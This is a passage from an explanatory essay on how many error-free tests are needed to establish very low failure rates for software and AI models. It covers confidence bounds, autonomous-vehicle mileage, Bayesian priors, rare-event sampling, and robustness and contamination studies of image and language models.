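A system can complete a test without errors and still have an error rate above zero. Similarly, a coin with a one-in-ten chance of landing tails, flipped five times, will land heads every time more often than not. The lowest error rate a test can establish depends mainly on the number of cases in it.

### Error-free tests and the 3/n bound

Suppose a system has a true error rate p per attempt, and testers draw n attempts independently from the operational profile. The chance that the system gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, an error-free run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so testers who see one can rule out large values of p. By convention, they rule out every value that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the 95 percent upper confidence bound, which solves

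(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

GPQA Diamond, a popular benchmark of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A perfect score shows only that the error rate on such questions is below about 1.5 percent, which is more than 4,000 times the six-sigma limit.

| Error rate to establish | Error-free testing needed at 95% confidence |
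|---|---|
| 1% | 300 tests |
| 0.1% | 3,000 tests |
| 0.01% (the upper limit for SIL 4, per demand) | 30,000 tests |
| 0.001% (five nines) | 300,000 tests |
| 3.4 per million (six sigma) | 881,000 tests |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single error during the test raises the number of attempts needed to show six-sigma reliability from 881,000 to about 1.4 million. At least one error is likely unless the system is much more reliable than six sigma. A system that makes exactly 3.4 errors per million attempts has only a 5 percent chance of completing 881,000 attempts without one. To have a 90 percent chance, a system would need a true error rate of about 0.12 per million, 28 times lower than the six-sigma rate.

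Still, 881,000 attempts is feasible for software, because developers can copy it and run the copies in parallel. If a person needs ten seconds to check each answer, checking them all takes about 2,450 hours, somewhat more than a year of full-time work. Testing can therefore establish six sigma per decision on some tasks, provided the attempts are independent draws from the operational profile and the checker makes almost no mistakes.

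The 3/n bound assumes independent tests, and test data can easily violate that assumption. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 881,000 frames in a little over eight hours, but they all come from one day's weather and a few roads. If a classifier read every frame correctly, the n in its bound would be closer to a few hundred than to 881,000.

### Life-critical software and driverless cars

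Targets for failures per hour are much harder to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Computing is much cheaper now, and a developer with a million processors could run 10 billion hours of tests in a little over a year, but would also need 10 billion hours of realistic flight data as input.

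Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that, unlike flight controls, act rarely and can be run much faster than real time in testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure in a program that acts ten times a second, but only 1.3 years for one that acts once a day.

Developers also fix the errors they find, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the rate of improvement. They used data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. To meet the same mission target while handling ten inputs a second, the program could fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. On the fitted trend, reaching that rate would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

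Common faults show up early in testing, while rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th, so each further improvement took proportionally more testing. They also cite data showing that conventional software has a long tail of rare faults too. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

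Running several programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates doesn't avoid long testing either, because testers would still have to show that the programs fail independently. Suppose that three separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if at least two of them fail together. If their failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10 billion hours. But shared mistakes might make two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would then probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

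The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the US research organisation RAND. It starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test.

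A fleet that has some fatal crashes can still demonstrate that it is safer than human drivers, but it must drive farther to do so. If its true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, it needs about 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. An 80 percent chance requires 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. At the assumed rate, about 99 people would die during that test.

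Rates of more frequent events take far less driving to test. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving car matches those rates would take 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million miles without a crash. A large commercial fleet could cover these distances quickly and might eventually cover enough to test the death rate, though paying passengers would be exposed to the risk during the test.

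Some safety engineers now think the calculation is irrelevant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and argued that every software update, and every change in a car's surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. He added that the human baseline varies widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. Ladkin (2025) replied that he saw nothing dated in the questions or the arithmetic, and that the two papers from 1993 had reached the same conclusion about aerospace software.

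Both can be right, since Koopman's objections make the task harder. If developers updated the software every week, RAND's hundred cars would cover about 420,000 miles between updates, or about 1/650 of the miles needed. Discarding all earlier miles seems too strict when an update is small. But Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the fixed program for a long time.

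Regulators have partly accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s never accepted a claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 error-free tests, which is feasible. Engineers then have to design the rest of the plant so that it doesn't depend on the software being more reliable than that.

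### Evidence from before the test

All of these figures are calculated as if the test were the only evidence, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. Before testing, they assign a probability to each possible error rate, and they adjust these probabilities as results come in. The initial probabilities are called the prior.

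Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this buys. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has the following chance of running for another t hours:

chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. In the simplest version of their formula, prior knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free running:

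chance of no failure = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If engineers want to conclude from a failure-free 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of running another million hours without failure, they must have believed before the test that it had an even chance of running 999,000 hours without failure.

A good record with earlier products could justify only a little of that belief. If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system won't be reliable enough, even assuming it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

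Engineers testing conventional software can sometimes use a stronger prior, which they call "possible perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. A short program that its developers have checked against a complete specification might be fault-free, and each error-free test makes this more likely. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this prior could apply to a learned model. If they are right, developers of learned systems cannot use the one prior that could support a reliability claim far beyond the length of the test.

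A prior can also raise the requirement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated part of the RAND calculation with several priors, assuming 43 deaths, about the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles. Every method required a prohibitive number of miles. A conservative method, designed to avoid hidden optimism in the prior, required 10 to 20 times more miles than the others.

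Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues adapted this kind of reasoning to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method, HIP-LLM, divides a model's work into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in Python inform the estimate for C++, but results in coding do not affect the estimate for law. The method then weights each part by its share of the operational profile and estimates the chance that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing.

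Since people disagree about priors, HIP-LLM uses a set of them and reports the range of answers. In a simpler example, suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without an error. An observer who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would now expect an error rate of about 0.1 percent. An observer who began with a confident estimate of 0.01 percent would now expect about 0.009 percent. The test barely changes the second observer's estimate. The elevenfold gap between the two observers comes entirely from their priors, so an honest report would give both numbers.

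HIP-LLM assumes every task is an independent draw and starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say it does not fit models that carry memory from one task to the next or work through long chains of actions with tools, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. It also needs an operational profile, which may be hard to obtain for a general-purpose assistant and may change quickly.

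### Sampling where the failures are

If most errors come from a few kinds of input, testers can instead concentrate on those inputs and then correct the estimated error rate for the oversampling. Engineers have long used this method, called rare-event sampling, on physical systems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models.

A tester using ordinary sampling needs about 10 million runs to measure an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size. That many runs is expensive when each one involves a long chain of written reasoning.

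Kim and colleagues generated their questions from nine templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. The templates came from GSM-Symbolic, a project that took some of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark and replaced their names and numbers with blanks. In one template, a fish of a given length has a given number of remoras attached, each of a given length, and the problem is to find the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's. The numbers in a version determine its correct answer, so nobody has to mark the questions by hand.

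The tests covered three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort. Each model answered a question 4 to 24 times, depending on the setting, and its most common answer counted as its response. This removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently.

Those errors were highly concentrated in problems with particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the model calculates two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86 percent of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had 1 cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. On another template, 81 percent of Gemini's failures involved an area of 35, and the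 model had trouble multiplying 35 by 43. These are the most striking cases, and failures on some other templates were much more spread out.

To find such values automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns from each batch of failures where to look next:

1. Give every possible value of every blank an equal chance, and draw a batch of between 500 and 100,000 questions.
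2. Run the model and keep only the questions it gets wrong. If there are none, draw another batch in the same way.
3. For each blank, work out how often each value appears among the failures, after correcting for any values that the sampling already favours.
4. Shift the sampling chances a tenth of the way towards these frequencies, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix the result with some plain uniform sampling, between 10 and 50 percent, so that no question becomes too unlikely to be drawn.
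6. Estimate the error rate from questions drawn this way, giving each failure a weight of P/Q.

P is the probability of drawing a question under uniform sampling, and Q is the probability of drawing it under the learned sampling. If the method draws a question ten times as often as uniform sampling would, each failure on it counts as P/Q = 1/10 of a failure. This weighting cancels the sampling bias, so the average still estimates the error rate under uniform sampling. The estimate is more precise than uniform sampling would give with the same number of runs, because the sample contains many more failures.

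The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with the area of 35. The next-best template gave a factor of about 17, and most savings were between 2 and 17. The method saved almost nothing on one template where Gemini failed 2.6 percent of the time and the failures had no strong pattern. Savings tended to grow as failures became rarer and more concentrated, which is encouraging for measuring very reliable systems.

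The resulting estimates reveal differences between models that ordinary benchmarks would miss. On the remora template, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of questions, Gemini on 0.0328 percent and Qwen on 0.0614 percent. Qwen made about 2.4 times as many errors as gpt-oss-20b. The lowest rate, 254 errors per million questions, is still about 75 times the six-sigma allowance, even though the questions were school arithmetic and the answers were chosen by majority vote.

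The precise estimates are for models with three to four nines of reliability, although the title refers to five. On templates where a model made no errors, Kim and colleagues could give only the ordinary statistical bound, which for a million runs is 5.3 errors per million at their stricter 99 percent confidence level. The method concentrates sampling on the kinds of failure found in early batches, so it never moves towards a kind too rare to appear in them.

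Testers may not be able to fully trust this precision in practice. Kim and colleagues report savings only for settings in which their 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true error rate about 99 percent of the time. They could check this because they had stored many answers to each question and resampled them a billion times to get a reference value. A tester with a large, expensive model would have no reference value, and if the sampling missed a cluster of failures, the interval could be narrow and wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small models because of the cost and that larger ones remain to be tested.

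The bigger limitation is that their error rates assume every version of a question is equally likely, and real users don't choose numbers uniformly. If 2/7 came up twice as often in real homework as in the template, gpt-oss-20b's error rate on the juggling problem would be about 80 percent higher. The mathematics would allow any other distribution, so a tester who knew the operational profile could use that instead. This is feasible for a form with a few blanks, but no one can list the "blanks" in a photograph of a street or write down the probability of each possible photograph. It's therefore unclear how well the method would transfer to the systems where it is most needed.

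### Errors in the answer key

Every calculation so far assumes that the testers know the right answers, but people wrote the answer keys for most benchmarks, and some of those answers are wrong.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how low an error rate the benchmark can measure. If 10 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, a perfect system scores 99 percent. A system that scores 99.5 percent must have matched at least five of the key's wrong answers, which suggests that it saw the key in training or learned from people who make the same mistakes. Differences between systems that score above 99 percent therefore mean very little.

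Correcting the answer key helps, but it can leave too few questions to establish a very low error rate. Vendrow and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that leading models such as OpenAI's o1 still answered about 0.1 percent of GSM8K questions incorrectly after the removal of label errors. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so 0.1 percent is one or two questions. A single error on a test of that size gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of about 0.36 percent, or 3,600 errors per million questions.

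A six-sigma test needs an extremely accurate answer key. If the people who label 881,000 examples mislabel one in a thousand, the key will contain about 880 wrong answers, and a perfect system will appear to make 1,000 errors per million. Testers can correct most of the key's errors by rechecking only the cases where the system and the key disagree, a manageable number if both are accurate.

That leaves the cases in which the system and the key are wrong in the same way. These are likely if the same people labeled both the training data and the key. A system that learned from them to call a scooter a bicycle will match a key that makes the same mistake, and nobody will recheck the answer. To show that shared errors are rarer than 3.4 per million, testers would also have to recheck about 881,000 of the agreed answers, using a method that doesn't repeat the original labelers' mistakes.

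## Experiments on changed and rare inputs

A laboratory test misses the errors a system makes on kinds of input that the test leaves out. If a share q of the inputs in use is of an untested kind, and the system gets a share r of those wrong, then

error in use = (1 − q) × laboratory error + q × r

A classifier that makes 1 error per million inputs in the laboratory is well within six sigma. But if 0.1 percent of its inputs in use are of an untested kind, and it fails on 5 percent of those, it makes about 51 errors per million inputs, 15 times the six-sigma limit. The rare inputs cause 50 of the 51 errors, so reducing the laboratory error to zero would hardly help.

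Most of the experiments below measure r by collecting unusual inputs and running models on them. Researchers can learn much less from them about q, which depends on where people use the system. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent on a set of strange photographs won't necessarily do badly in a warehouse where such views never occur.

A score can fall on new inputs for at least four reasons. The model may have seen the test questions in training, which would make its measured error rate too low. It may rely on an incidental cue, such as the grass that usually surrounds a cow, and fail on ordinary inputs that lack it. The test may include every kind of input but have a smaller share of hard ones than occurs in use. Or the new inputs may include kinds that were in neither the training data nor the test. The remedy depends on the cause. Fresh test questions remove the effect of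 memorisation, for example, but don't supply missing kinds of input.

### Two image tests rebuilt from the original recipe

The mildest change is to collect new inputs in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They took candidate images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and followed the original labeling instructions. This produced 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. They then ran models from about a decade of research on both the old and the new sets.

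Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

Recht and colleagues observe that the more accurate models lost fewer points, and they describe this as greater robustness. Error rates give a different impression. The CIFAR-10 model with the fewest errors had the largest proportional increase:

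| CIFAR-10 model | Error, original test | Error, new test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (predates deep networks) | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| cuda-convnet | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| VGG | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

Chance cannot explain the drops, since random error on 10,000 images is only about one point either way. Overuse of the old test sets is also unlikely to be the main cause. If the drops came from researchers spending years choosing models by their scores on those sets, later models should have gained little on new images. But each point of improvement on the old test went with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a constant loss that affected all models equally.

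They think the new images were a little harder. At least ten paid workers had looked at each ImageNet candidate and said whether it showed the class. The researchers built three versions of the new test, all with correct labels, which differed only in how many workers had to agree. When an average of 73 percent of the workers had selected each image, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85 percent it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93 percent it rose by 2.1. Changing the required level of agreement, a detail of data cleaning that few benchmark users hear about, moved the score by 14 points, more than almost all the progress among the deep networks they tested.

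*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), a later critique of the ImageNet result, attributes part of the drop to the small number of workers who rated each image. Ten people give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, and some doubtful images get a good score by luck. Matching the new images to the old ones on these scores therefore produces a set that is harder than its scores indicate. When the critics used five workers instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as this explanation predicts. In one of their analyses, the original drop shrank to 5 points.

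The critique seems right but not very reassuring for anyone who needs a low error rate. A 5-point drop in accuracy adds 50,000 errors per million inputs, and the people who rebuilt these tests were trying hard to keep them the same.

### Unusual views, damaged images and new locations

Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 images, by asking people to photograph household objects at home in specified positions, angles and rooms. A chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading models were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. People have little trouble recognising a chair on its side, which suggests that the models had partly learned how and where people usually photograph chairs.

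Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, artificial snow and compression, to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, falls from about 76 percent on the clean photographs to an average of about 39 percent on the corrupted ones.

Both results measure r under conditions the researchers chose. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), comes closer to actual use because its shifts occurred naturally. It includes images from wildlife cameras in new locations, satellite images from later years, and tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. On those slides, a standard model's accuracy fell from about 93 to about 70 percent.

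D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found a related problem they call *underspecification*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet but differed much more on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Many different rules fit the training data equally well, and which one a training run finds depends on chance. The ordinary test can't distinguish these rules because they agree on ordinary inputs. So a developer who retrains a model and gets the same score can't assume the new version will fail on the same unusual inputs as the old one, or equally often.

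Stanford research funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it is difficult to find a single test that can stand in for all the others. The Stanford group trained and evaluated more than 500 models to recognise animal species, cancer in medical images, and land use in satellite images. They measured each model's accuracy on data like the training data, its accuracy on slightly different data, its ability to flag very different data, the quality of its confidence estimates, and its resistance to deliberate tampering.

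Almost every change in training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved performance on slightly different data but had no clear effect on confidence estimates or on flagging unfamiliar images. The group concluded that performance in actual use, which nobody had measured, might not improve either.

Pre-training was the main exception. Models that learned a loosely related task from a large dataset before learning the target task had combined reliability scores more than 10 percent higher, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar data. Pre-training on images paired with text worked best. These results give some reason to think the large drops reported in 2019 overstate the problem for newer models, most of which start from broad pre-training.

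### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Language models allow a more controlled experiment, because a researcher can change one detail of a question and work out the new answer exactly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote the 100 GSM8K templates, nine of which Kim and colleagues later used. They filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers and tested 25 models on the resulting questions. They also made GSM-NoOp, a set in which each problem includes an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total.

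| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

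The middle column provides only weak evidence for this. A model that gets 87 of 100 questions right has a standard error of more than 3 points, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges in its appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer. Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how scores varied among the 50 sets of new questions. But GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, less than the roughly 2.2 points that chance alone would produce on sets of 100 questions at that accuracy.

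Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. Their analysis accounts for a model's tendency to get many versions of the same question right or wrong together. Performance changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in 4 of the 8. Large numbers made no difference when the models wrote a short program to do the calculation.

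Much of the apparent reasoning failure thus came from a change in how often the problems required hard arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. The models they tested all had fewer than 30 billion parameters and were no longer recent, so the result is more useful for correcting the historical record than for describing current systems.

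When irrelevant remarks were added to the questions, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 92.7 to 77.4 percent, which is far too much to be chance. School problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so using every number usually gives the right answer, but this fails when someone adds an irrelevant one. Some of the questions are a bit unfair, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a careful person might also wonder whether to subtract the donations.

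*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reused the same 100 problems to test four models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi4-mini. The 4,473 test questions include paraphrases, typing errors, altered layouts, irrelevant sentences and padding, at up to five levels of severity. The stronger models handled changes in wording, spelling and layout well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context well, but GPT-4o-mini did not, so the weakness found in o1-mini seems to have shrunk in at least one newer model.

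All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at declining questions that lacked essential information. All four also failed on problems with contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the problem. This last result is open to dispute, because a model that obeys an instruction in its prompt is not obviously making an error.

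Golsefid counts a model as having collapsed when its accuracy drops below 80 percent of its starting level. This threshold is sensible for comparing weak and strong models but very loose for engineering. A model's accuracy could fall from 99.9 to 80 percent, a 200-fold increase in errors, without crossing it.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on large parts of the public internet, which contains many benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has seen the questions can score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this training-data contamination, and the most direct check is to write new questions and keep them private.

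Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, written without the help of a language model, and kept them unpublished. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, so contamination inflated some models' scores but did not explain high scores in general. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions tended to lose more, which is what memorisation would produce.

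The CRUXEval benchmark tests whether a model can predict what a short Python function will return for a given input. For *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) kept 684 of the functions and automatically generated ten new inputs for each.

| Model | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, new inputs | Functions with all ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
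| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same benchmark score, but GPT-5.2 made about 30 times as many errors on new inputs. Its errors were concentrated in particular functions. If they had been spread evenly, it would have got all ten inputs right on only about 10 percent of the functions, but the actual share was higher.

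GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent only on the original questions in their original wording. Its score also fell to about 76 percent when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables in the code but kept the original inputs. It fell to 76 percent again when they left the code and inputs unchanged but added instructions to watch for data types and program crashes.

Spiess and colleagues don't show that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmark, although a model that had would behave like this. They suggest instead that the smaller GPT-5 Nano may be less closely fitted to its training data. They ran all three models on default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning before the answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of the best that GPT-5.2 can do. But a developer who reads "99 percent" and uses the default settings would expect one error in a hundred and get one in five on these new inputs.

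### Typing errors and rearranged text

Users rarely word their questions the way benchmarks do. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies small changes, such as odd spacing, typing errors and paraphrases, to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Across four categories of change, the average loss in performance ranged from 0.4 to 6.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8 to 9.3 percent for GPT-5. These averages are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's largest loss runs from 4 to 17 percent.

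*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect from simulated keyboard errors. GPT-5.4 was about 91 percent accurate on clean questions. In its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, it lost an average of 14.7 points, the largest loss among the leading systems tested. Each test had 100 questions, so any single figure could be several points off.

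These findings seem to conflict with Golsefid's, in which the stronger models tolerated misspellings. The number of errors per question probably differs, and so do the tasks. The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more fragile, but in *Brittlebench* it made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust on most of the benchmarks.

Typing errors, unlike chairs in bathrooms, are common, so q is large. If one message in 20 contains as many mistakes as the test questions did, a loss of 14.7 points on those messages adds 0.05 × 0.147, or about 7,350 errors per million messages. That is more than 2,000 times the six-sigma allowance.

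More drastic distortions matter less in practice. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. They reversed the words, wrote the problem in a zigzag on a grid, or interleaved it with another problem letter by letter, and each time they told the model how to undo the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Among models with openly published weights, accuracy fell by up to 54 percent on average. Users almost never send text scrambled in these ways, so q is close to zero, and the result is mainly of interest as a sign of how far the leading models have moved ahead of the others.

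A second experiment by Golikov and colleagues is much closer to normal use. They put several unrelated, undistorted problems in one message and scored only the last answer. All the open models they tested, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on a problem when they had to solve others first. A test that presents one question at a time would not detect this drop.

### Cases that the test left out entirely

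The functions in CRUXEval always return a value on the benchmark's inputs. In real work, programs also crash, and a crash is often why a programmer turns to a model. Spiess and colleagues collected inputs that make the functions fail and asked models what would happen, using the benchmark's original wording. Gemini 3 Pro identified the right error 49 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 15 percent. Most of the wrong answers were plausible but made-up return values.

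The formula from the start of the section applies directly. On inputs that don't cause a crash, Gemini 3 Pro has an error rate of 0.64 percent. If one input in a hundred causes a crash, its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.64% + 0.01 × 51.4% ≈ 1.15%

The rare cases nearly double the number of errors, even though the model is almost perfect on everything else.

Spiess and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on these inputs to 98 percent, and GPT-5.2's to 81 percent, just by adding an instruction to consider crashes, with one worked example. The original prompt was worded as a request for a value, with no mention of crashes, so the low scores partly reflect models that followed their instructions too literally. Once a developer knows about a rare kind of input, a line in the prompt or some extra training data may prevent most of the errors it causes. But the developer has to think of that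 input first, and the original score of 99 percent gave no reason to look for it.

Systems that learn by trial and error can be even more narrowly fitted to their surroundings. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned to fly a course this way and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the course slightly, human champions easily beat the drones trained this way. The software had learned to fly only the original course and lacked the pilots' general skill at flying drones.

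### Rankings that hold and error rates that don't

There is good evidence that the model with the better benchmark score usually stays better under new conditions, so someone who only wants to choose between two models can often rely on the benchmark. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the original scores closely predicted the new ones, and the order of the models barely changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly close relationships for many models across a range of natural shifts in the data. *Brittlebench* reports rank correlations between about 0.80 and 0.97 for its altered prompts, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

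A stable ranking still leaves the error rate open, especially close to zero. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

If the linear trend held up to 100 percent, a model with a perfect score on the original test would score 96.3 percent on the new one, which is 37,000 errors per million.

They also found a better fit by converting each accuracy into standard deviations of a normal curve, as the six-sigma convention does, and relating the converted scores by a straight line. On that scale, each of the five CIFAR-10 models in the table above drops by about 0.45 standard deviations, less than a third of the 1.5-sigma drift that manufacturers allow for. If the same shift applied to a model at six sigma on the original test, its margin would fall from 4.5 standard deviations to 4.05, and it would make about 26 errors per million on the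 new test.

Both formulas fit the same models reasonably well, but at six sigma their predictions differ by a factor of about 1,400. No model in the experiment was nearly accurate enough to show which formula is closer at that level. The more optimistic figure also depends on the assumption that image difficulty follows a normal curve even in the tail, which Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, not as the true explanation. That assumption would fail if even one image in ten thousand were of a kind the model always gets wrong, since those images alone would add 100 errors per million.

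Models sometimes rank differently on changed inputs than on the original benchmark. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between accuracy on the original and changed data for the tissue slides in WILDS and some artificially corrupted images. Models with the same benchmark score can also perform differently on other images if their training data differed. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3 percent and the ResNet scored 32.6 percent.

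## Experiments on language-model agents: repeated runs and long tasks

A language model can give different results on the same input. This matters most for agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a customer's booking. An agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow, so one successful run reveals little about its error rate on that task.

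### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

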